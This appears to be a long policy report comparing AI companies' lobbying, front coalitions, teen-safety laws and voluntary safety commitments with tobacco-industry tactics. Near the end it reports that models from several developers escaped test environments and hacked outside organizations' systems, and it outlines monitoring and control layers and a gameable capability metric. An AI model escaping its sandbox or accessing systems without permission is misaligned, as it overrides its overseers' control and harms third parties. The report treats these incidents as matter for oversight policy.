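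| Public First | Two former members of Congress | $40 million from Anthropic to its nonprofit, plus donors it need not name | Partly | Probably |
| Encode | Sneha Revanur, who founded it as a high school student | Mostly philanthropic grants | No hidden company sponsor has come to light | Yes |

Encode is the easiest case because its donors did not create it. Revanur started it in 2020, before ChatGPT or Anthropic existed, to oppose the use of algorithms in bail decisions. Donors may have helped it grow and influenced which issues it took up.

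Public First is harder to classify. Anthropic announced its gifts, so it did not hide its role, and Carson was working on AI policy before the gifts arrived. But Anthropic sells AI and may gain from rules that it can meet more easily than its rivals can. Voters could also learn no more about AI from the network's advertisements than from Leading the Future's. A Texas voter was no more likely to guess that Anthropic had given money to the nonprofit behind one commercial than that Andreessen's money was behind another.

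Some smaller groups on this side also have names that suggest a popular movement. White reports that You Can Push Back, a super PAC that supported a Democrat in Colorado, depends on one crypto billionaire, Chris Larsen. Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), Democratic organizers founded it with tech workers' support, and it had less than $400,000 in July, when Leading the Future had about $31 million.

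Such groups can draw on real public hostility to AI. A Gallup poll found that 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. But opponents mostly gave environmental and quality-of-life reasons, while Encode and Public First are largely concerned with the safety of the models. Opposing a local data center therefore doesn't imply support for the RAISE Act.

The clearest difference from tobacco is that the AI industry is split. Philip Morris and RJ Reynolds disagreed about tactics, but neither gave $40 million to a group that wanted stricter tobacco laws. Because AI companies and their investors back opposing sides, each side has a reason to expose the other, and reporters have heard about fake journalists and secret contracts within months instead of decades. The people exposing these tactics are not always transparent themselves. A reader commenting on Johnston's article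 about Acutus praised the investigation but complained that its publisher, Model Republic, named no author on its about page and should disclose its funding.

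## Do AI companies use business allies and child-safety programs as tobacco did?

AI investors can pay for election advertising on their own. But legislators holding hearings on a bill want to hear from the people it would affect, and startups are more sympathetic witnesses than a large AI company. Child-safety groups can also help the company by vouching for rules it can accept.

### Startups against SB 1047

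In 2024 the California legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required AI developers to reduce the risk of catastrophes such as major cyberattacks. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but many of its opponents spoke for much smaller companies. Y Combinator, which invests in young startups, wrote a letter against the bill that listed more than 140 companies as signatories, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The venture capital investors' association, NVCA (2024), reminded legislators that more than 4,200 California AI startups had raised money since 2020. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Governor Gavin Newsom that nearly a third of the state's small businesses were using AI to increase their profits.

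Larger companies also had ties to the opposition. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) lists the signers of another letter, including Engine, which represents startups, and NetChoice, which represents big internet companies. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were all either lobbying against the bill or members of groups that were, though members don't necessarily share all of a trade group's positions.

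Few of the 4,200 startups can have spent close to $100 million on one model, so most would not have had to comply with the bill. They still had reason to worry, because many startups build products on models that larger developers let anyone download. A developer that feared liability for what strangers did with its model might stop releasing it. Opponents also expected training costs to rise enough to put some startups over the threshold.

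Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and left out smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. The startups had complained of nearly the opposite.

### The American Innovators Network

In April 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and three AI and energy companies launched the American Innovators Network to represent "Little Tech". Its director, Vanessa Day, was a vice president at Targeted Victory (Axios, 2025), the consulting firm with ties to Leading the Future, which Andreessen Horowitz also funds.

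Unlike the Beverly Hills Restaurant Association, which hid its sponsors, the American Innovators Network named its partners when it launched. But the label "Little Tech" does not fully describe their interests. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both own stakes in OpenAI, as Transformer reported, so they gain when either startups or OpenAI avoid the cost of regulation.

The network's first big campaign was in New York, against the RAISE Act and other AI bills. In a memo to legislators, it claimed to support "thoughtful regulation of genuinely high-risk AI applications" (quoted in Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*, 2025). On its campaign page, *Stop the RAISE Act*, it warned that early-stage startups "could be forced to shut down". But the RAISE Act was aimed at developers that had spent more than $100 million on training. The network also attacked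 two other bills on that page, and its warning may fit those better.

The network also backed a national pause on state AI laws. In *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation*, it promised to have supporters in all 50 states contact their senators, while it worked with state legislators on its own model laws.

### What would the rules cost?

The network has a stronger case against laws that do cover small companies. In 2026 it opposed two California bills on children's use of chatbots, AB 2023 and SB 1119. It argued that yearly risk assessments and independent audits would cost startups disproportionately, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026), a staff analysis. This is plausible because much of an audit's cost does not depend on the company's size. A $200,000 audit would take 10% of the annual revenue of a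 startup earning $2 million, but only 0.001% for a company earning $20 billion.

These figures are invented, because the objections the committee summarized contain no real ones. Researchers could at least check the Tobacco Institute's claim of a 30% loss for Beverly Hills.

Laws already in force don't yet provide much evidence of what AI regulation costs companies. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, complained in 2026 that the industry was still preparing to comply with SB 243, California's first chatbot law. In an objection reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119*, it said there was "no empirical record" of how that law was working. If so, there can't be much of a record of its costs either. SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI, took effect in January 2026, but its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500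 million in annual revenue, so it reveals little about the effects on startups. Outsiders may never get data as good as the restaurants' sales tax records, since a company's spending on lawyers and audits usually appears only in its own accounts.

Even without figures, startups' opposition to audits is better evidence of a real interest than restaurants' opposition to smoking bans was. Philip Morris had to persuade restaurant owners that a ban would cost them money, but a startup that runs a chatbot for teenagers doesn't need an investor to tell it that an audit is expensive.

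It is also less independent. Startups need investors' money, and many also need large developers' models. A founder whose investor asks for a signature has reasons to sign other than the bill itself, so 140 names collected by one investor are weaker evidence than 140 separate complaints. The same was true of the long member list of Get Government Off Our Back.

### ChatGPT for Teens

Several AI companies added protections for teenagers after families sued. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. That September, OpenAI announced that parents would be able to link their accounts to their children's, turn off features such as memory, and be notified if the system detected acute distress. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that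 play characters, had also been sued, and it barred users under 18.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a separate version of ChatGPT, on August 18, 2026. O'Leary (2026) explains in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* that the company automatically puts users into this version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. These users can't turn off the protections. OpenAI's rules forbid the model from having romantic conversations with minors, encouraging them to depend on it emotionally, or claiming to be human.

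Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" commercials asked young people not to smoke, but the company didn't change its cigarettes. OpenAI is changing its product, which could do much more good. But OpenAI also wants 14-year-olds as customers, which no cigarette maker could admit to. It has good reason to make ChatGPT safe enough for parents to allow, but also to keep whatever brings teenagers back.

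The early controls were easy to avoid. In October 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, got around them in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. Age prediction should help, because it can apply to an account that no parent has linked. Bans on individual users have the same weakness. OpenAI closed the account of an 18-year-old Canadian after its systems flagged posts about gun violence. The company discovered that she had opened a second account only after she killed eight people in February 2026.

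### Rival ballot measures

OpenAI was meanwhile trying to influence what the law would require. In 2025 Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, sponsored AB 1064, a California bill to keep children away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Newsom vetoed it that October because he thought it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of the products. Common Sense Media blamed the technology lobby in its response, *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*.

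The group then planned a ballot measure for November 2026 with new bans on children's use of some AI systems. OpenAI prepared a competing measure that largely reflected existing law, CalMatters (2026) reported. Each measure provided that the one with more "yes" votes would win, so voters who wanted to protect children could have approved both and ended up with the weaker one. Proposition 188, Philip Morris's weak smoking measure, could have confused voters in a similar way.

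In January 2026 the two organizations merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026), which wrote the combined text, called it "the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the nation". The act would have required companies to use technology to identify children, and banned simulated romantic relationships and advertising targeted at children. The compromise spared Common Sense Media from campaigning against a company with far more money.

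In March, other child-safety and privacy groups wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, objected that the protections were too narrow, that the measure limited families' ability to sue, and that OpenAI should not write the rules for harms it was responsible for. The measure would also have amended the state constitution, so legislators would probably have needed another statewide vote to strengthen it.

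### A coalition that left out its sponsor

The campaign for the measure did not prominently disclose OpenAI's backing, a problem tobacco researchers would recognize. Three OpenAI lawyers formed a political committee on January 8, and the company pledged $10 million, according to Mysterium VPN's summary of a San Francisco Standard investigation. In February, emails to child-safety groups described the measure as "sponsored by Common Sense" and named OpenAI only in the fine print of an attached flyer.

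After Common Sense Media met with its critics that month, the sponsors put the measure on hold and turned to the legislature. The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition launched publicly in March and asked child-safety groups to endorse a list of policy priorities. Its homepage did not mention OpenAI, its only funder, and the new emails no longer did so even in fine print. Some of the people involved were surprised to learn that OpenAI was paying. One nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling", according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. At least two groups withdrew, according to *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, an encyclopedia article.

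Futurism called the coalition a front group, and the term fits here even in its narrow sense. The coalition most resembles the Tobacco Institute's Consumer Tax Alliance, whose members were also real organizations with sincere views. In OpenAI's favor, it had announced its support for the ballot measure in January, and Common Sense Media was a real partner with its own aims. But the announcement did little to help a small charity that received an email in March and did not know the two campaigns were connected.

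### Adam's Law

AB 2023 and SB 1119 both built on the ballot measure's framework. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes months of sometimes tense negotiations over SB 1119, which legislators named Adam's Law after Raine. OpenAI had opposed state AI laws a year earlier but now wanted to shape this one. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part, and Anthropic negotiated an exemption because it doesn't allow users under 18.

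The industry won several changes. According to the staff of the committee chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had written AB 1064, most of the amendments planned in April responded to the concerns of a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce. One removed a provision for sharing audit reports with private advocacy groups. Another let companies give every user the protections meant for children instead of checking ages. But legislators also planned to make some rules stricter, such as giving companies 12 hours instead of 24 to notify a parent of a serious risk.

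On August 28, three days before the final vote, legislators narrowed the situations in which families could sue. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, which cites Politico, reports that OpenAI's chief executive tried to reach the governor that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly, and no public evidence connects Altman to the change. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, says the final law lets families sue over harmful responses and over failures in crisis referrals, parental notices and default settings. Those grounds cover most of what the Raine family alleges. Families apparently cannot sue over a missed audit or risk assessment.

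The law passed the Senate by 39 to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on September 10. By late 2026 this was the fate of the main proposals:

| Proposal | Approach | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1064 | No companion chatbots for children if foreseeably capable of certain harms | Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 |
| Common Sense Media's ballot measure | New bans on what AI systems children could use | Merged with OpenAI's in January 2026 |
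| Joint ballot measure | Age checks, limits on content and advertising, audits | The sponsors paused it in early 2026 |
| New York's S 9051 | Builds on the wording of AB 1064 | Passed by the summer of 2026 |
| Adam's Law | Children may use chatbots, with default limits, audits and liability | Newsom signed it in September 2026 |

Adam's Law is weaker than AB 1064 in one important way. AB 1064 would have kept a chatbot from children if the company could foresee certain harms. Adam's Law instead requires the company to take "reasonable measures" to prevent harmful responses, so the company may argue that it tried. Adam's Law goes further in other ways, by requiring independent audits and time limits that only a parent can change.

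Common Sense Media supported the final law and can reasonably claim that working with OpenAI helped produce it. The groups that refused to join can also claim some credit, because their opposition helped move the question from a ballot measure to the legislature, where they could ask for changes. The National Association of State Boards of Education got much less from working with the Tobacco Institute.

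### Do the programs work?

No known document shows an AI company judging its teen protections by the bills they stop, as Philip Morris judged its youth programs. OpenAI publicly cites its finding that, in a given week, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it for learning, information, skills or productivity. This shows that teenagers find ChatGPT useful, but it is no better a measure of safety than the number of children who saw Philip Morris's commercials, because a teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also confide in it.

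OpenAI can estimate how many of its users are in distress. According to the committee's analysis, the company's data suggest that about 560,000 weekly users may show signs of psychosis or mania. Similar figures for teenagers, from before and after OpenAI introduced each protection, would be much more informative than its current measure, especially if outsiders could check them.

Adam's Law will require companies to hire independent auditors and send the findings to the state's attorney general. OpenAI supports this requirement, which TechNet opposed. In November 2026, OpenAI pledged $2 million for a research network on AI and children. The researchers will keep control of their conclusions and publish negative results, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. Tobacco companies paid for an evaluation of the LifeSkills course, but it never settled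 whether the course worked.

The tobacco programs left out addiction and advertising, the subjects most awkward for the companies. OpenAI's rules address emotional dependence, but the company has defended the memory feature, which lets ChatGPT use what a teenager said in earlier conversations. The April version of AB 2023 would have turned memory off for children unless a parent agreed. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory". It argues that memory helps ChatGPT detect worrying patterns and lets students continue long projects. The committee cites researchers who warn that personalization can reinforce a troubled user's beliefs. Both may be true for different teenagers. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to prefer its own view, because people find it harder to give up a chatbot that uses their past conversations.

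AI companies are also paying for education. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a union, announced a $23 million academy to train teachers in AI, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Teachers there learn to use the kind of product the sponsors sell, so the academy is closer to marketing than LifeSkills was. But the money does not seem to have silenced the union's members. In 2026 its California affiliate, CFT, asked legislators to strengthen SB 1119 by banning companies from programming chatbots to simulate affection or friendship with children.

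Tobacco companies cited their youth programs to argue that no law was necessary. OpenAI came close to this when it answered Common Sense Media's ballot measure with one that mostly restated existing law. By August 2026, however, it was citing its teen protections as a reason to pass Adam's Law. A company that has already built such protections loses little when a law requires them, but its smaller competitors may find them expensive. Under Adam's Law, a chatbot's operator must either determine every user's age or treat everyone as a minor (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). OpenAI had an age prediction system before the law passed, while a startup may have to buy or build one. Tobacco companies used small businesses as the public face of their fight against smoking bans, but OpenAI, the largest chatbot company, and the startups' lobby took opposite sides on Adam's Law.

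## Do AI companies' voluntary commitments forestall regulation or prepare it?

OpenAI supported California's chatbot law after already building much of what the law required. Since 2023, the leading AI developers have made promises, often at the request of governments, about how they test and guard their most powerful models. Such promises can give legislators a reason to delay regulation, as the cigarette makers' codes sometimes did. They can also show legislators what companies are able to do, which makes a law easier to write.

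### The White House pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight commitments to President Biden's administration. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models (have testers attack them in search of dangerous behavior), to protect model weights (the files that make up a trained model), and to report publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.

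Biden's officials presented the pledges as a stopgap. In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they wrote of working with companies "to take steps now" while moving "urgently on regulatory action". The first announcement, summarized in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), included plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. Cigarette makers, by contrast, announced their 1964 code to head off a rule the FTC had already proposed.

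The reporters O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that some of the pledges called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

Part of the arrangement became binding in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers of the largest new models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress had passed nothing to replace it. Nobody withdrew the voluntary pledges, which were meant to last until regulation arrived, so they remained in place after the order was revoked.

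### Did the companies keep them?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording, and looked for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

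OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored 13%. The average was 53%.

A zero on a question means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke the commitment. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. This distinction matters most for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks.) Companies have good reason to keep their security measures secret from thieves, though a few did disclose something.

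Other scores were too generous. The average for labeling AI-generated images and sound was 92%, but half the companies made no models that produced either, and they usually got credit anyway. Without the four questions on labeling, the overall average falls to about 47%.

The companies did well on promises that also helped their sales. All 16, for example, reported what their models could do. But only Anthropic showed that it had a program to detect insiders who might steal or misuse a model, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every danger named in the pledges.

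Even a perfect score would not prove that the pledges changed anything, because a company may have promised what it was already doing. Wang and colleagues suspect this is why the first seven signers averaged 69% and the next eight only 45%. Producers of cigarette commercials had likewise said that the 1964 code largely asked for what they were already doing.

An earlier check by MIT Technology Review, which Wang and colleagues cite, relied on what six of the first seven companies told a journalist. It also found more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking than of sharing information or letting outsiders report flaws.

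### Frontier safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more demanding promises. Each would publish a frontier safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below limits it had set. By March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks.

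A typical framework names a danger, such as a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and describes the tests for it. It then lists the safeguards the company must have in place before releasing such a model or, in some cases, before training a stronger one. This is much more specific than a pledge to "advance AI safety research", but each company writes its own framework, runs most of the tests and can change the text.

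Companies have both tightened and loosened their frameworks. In 2025 Google DeepMind added tests for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. In April that year, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any adjustment and to remain more protective than the competitor.

Anthropic made the largest retreat. In its 2023 framework, it committed to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, it stopped promising to do so regardless of what other developers did. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

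Restaurant owners had the same reason not to go smoke-free alone, and the argument may be correct. But it applied just as well in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A commitment to stop matters most when competitors are close behind, which is also when it is hardest to keep. Lorillard left the cigarette code when it wanted to advertise a new low-tar brand. Anthropic had no partners, so it could change its framework without leaving an agreement.

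### How promises became law

In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, California's governor signed SB 53, which made the frameworks a legal requirement. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. They can still revise it, but must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern.

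Signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a developer that refuses, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. By contrast, a company that left the 1964 cigarette code escaped its rules altogether.

These laws suggest that the commitments prepared regulation. Legislators did not have to invent safety tests for a technology that few of them understood, because they could require companies to do what the best ones already claimed to be doing. Those claims also made it harder for the companies that had made them to call the duties impossible.

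But this approach can also limit what a law requires. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, but SB 53 did not. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but "months of negotiations featuring heavy industry influence" removed it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A company that can be fined for breaking its framework also has a reason to promise less in the next version.

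While California was debating SB 53, OpenAI tried to substitute voluntary arrangements for compliance with state rules. In August 2025 it asked the governor to treat developers as complying with the state's requirements if they had signed the European code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had a reasonable argument against duplicate paperwork, but its proposal would have made California depend on arrangements the state could not enforce or strengthen.

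### Three bills in Illinois

In 2026 the two companies took opposite sides over who should pay if AI causes a catastrophe. OpenAI backed SB 3444, an Illinois bill that State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced on February 4, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The bill covered events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer would not be liable for such an event if it published a safety plan and did not cause the harm "intentionally or recklessly".

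Munis (2026) found in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the Illinois bill had no way to enforce the plans. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on stricter liability bills, called its approach "pretty indefensible" because it gave near-total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, another law professor, said intent would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. OpenAI responded that the bill reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

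Liability matters because it affects how much a company will spend on prevention. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and a safeguard costing $40 million would halve that chance. The safeguard reduces the expected damage by $50 million:

(0.01 − 0.005) × $10 billion = $50 million

A company that would have to pay for the damage gains $10 million by installing the safeguard. If the company is protected from liability, installing it costs $40 million, so the company has reason to do so only if it also cares about its reputation or the victims. Liability has limits too, because the damage can exceed what a company is able to pay, which is one reason to want safety rules as well.

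SB 3444 resembled the partial smoking laws that tobacco companies promoted abroad as "the Spanish model", since both offered legislators a mild measure that looked like action. In one respect SB 3444 was weaker than no new law, because without it victims could at least try to sue for ordinary carelessness.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, said a transparency law should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The company instead supported SB 3261, which would have required published safety and child-protection plans and a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. SB 3261 would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death.

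Experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. On July 6, Governor JB Pritzker instead signed a third bill, SB 315, which made Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The industry lobbied hard against it, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

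The auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. Even so, this is more than Robert Meyner could offer as administrator of the cigarette code, because the companies he supervised had hired him and could withdraw from the code.

### A federal law in place of state laws

Illinois legislators estimated that their state, California and New York make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). A developer is unlikely to write separate safety frameworks for the other 47 states, so the law firm Crowell & Moring called the three states' laws "essentially a national framework" in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Congress could undo that framework by preempting the state laws.

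The first serious attempt to preempt state AI laws, in 2025, would have stopped states from enforcing them for ten years without putting federal rules in their place. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued against it in the New York Times, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republicans sought support for similar language that November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025), but they failed again. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move since then, arguing that no president or agency can erase a state's laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

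On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

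The draft was stronger than Illinois's law in some respects. Its audits would be twice as frequent and would apply to the leading developers wherever they operated. The freeze is harder to judge, because states have written most American AI rules so far, and three years is a long time in this field. If Congress had passed such a freeze for 2027 through 2029, Illinois could have lost its first two years of audits.

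Tobacco companies wanted weak state laws that no town could strengthen, while the California Restaurant Association accepted preemption in exchange for a strict ban. By that comparison, the 2025 proposal was much closer to the tobacco companies' position than the 2026 draft was. (Illinois's own law reserves AI regulation to the state and forbids towns to add to it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).)

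By early December 2026, Congress had still not preempted the states' AI laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard has become possible.

### The White House accord

In the summer and fall of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had got out of control during tests. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta reported incidents of their own. All three companies had frontier safety frameworks.

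Trump's response was another voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, he and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and use.
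- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The signers accepted that turning these measures into law might eventually make sense. But Trump, who had resisted new safety rules, called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Basu (2026) concluded in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord made self-regulation Washington's answer to the incidents.

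British ministers who had negotiated agreements with cigarette makers also had to defend them as a success. The companies did not need to cite the accord against a bill, because the president had already done so on their behalf. The five tests for the tobacco codes show how it compares with the earlier commitments:

| Test | White House pledges of 2023 | Frontier safety frameworks | Accord of 2026 |
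|---|---|---|---|
| Specific duties | Some, but many were vague | Often, though each company writes its own | Four layers, with little detail |
| Outside monitoring | No system for it | Up to the company, unless a law requires it | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| Penalties | None | None, unless a law makes them binding | None |
| Coverage | 16 companies by 2024 | Companies that chose to publish one | Six companies |
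| Cited against legislation | Officials announced them with plans for a law | States used them as the basis for laws | Trump preferred it to new rules |

The accord improves on the 2023 pledges by having an outside auditor, but its coverage is worse because Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the pledges, have not signed the accord.

### Slowing down by choice

In November 2026 Amodei asked for a law that would go much further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, testing by the government or organizations it licenses, and evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block dangerous models, including ones a company used only internally. Developers would also have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors.

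Two other parts of the proposal distinguish it from most industry-backed bills. Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had followed every rule (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

Amodei also announced what Anthropic would do without a law. It had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January so that it could improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American developers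 are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new model for research on more capable ones.

The six-week delay may hurt Anthropic more than it helps the public. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wrote that this was probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so the next model can benefit from what they learn.

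The waiting period does better in the group's model because it slows the use of each new AI system to build the next. If Anthropic's 14-day wait continued throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Lifland says these forecasts are highly uncertain. The group wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by negotiations with China, because it thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

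### Who measures the limit?

On the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

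Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives each word that comes next a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. At one in two, its perplexity is 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1. More capable models generally have lower scores.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push developers toward reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from rewards. A model trained that way could become much better at hacking, for example, without predicting ordinary text any better.

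The tar figures in cigarette advertisements were easy to check but misleading. A perplexity limit could also be easy to verify yet fail to limit the danger. Kaplan's company competes with OpenAI and may have a commercial interest in which measure developers adopt, but the objection does not depend on that interest.

Outside evaluators can look at more than one number. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to its employees'. In *An update on independent evaluators*, it wrote that it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

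These evaluators might have been useful earlier. On the day of the White House accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An embedded evaluator can publish such a warning, which an employee may have to leak to be heard. But both companies invited their evaluators, and without a law they don't have to invite them again.

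### The antitrust suit

Slowing down could hurt each developer less if they did it together. Competition law makes this risky, because competitors who agree to hold back a product usually harm their customers. On September 18, 2026, subscribers to several chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

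Similar public statements do not amount to an agreement, and the companies were still releasing new models. But a suit like this can discourage them from discussing an actual agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that November opposed a formal exemption but favored guidance from regulators.

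The experts had reason to be cautious, since an exemption for safety talks could also cover an agreement to keep out smaller competitors. A law that slowed every developer equally would avoid the problem, because developers would not need to make agreements with each other.

### Can a company mean it?

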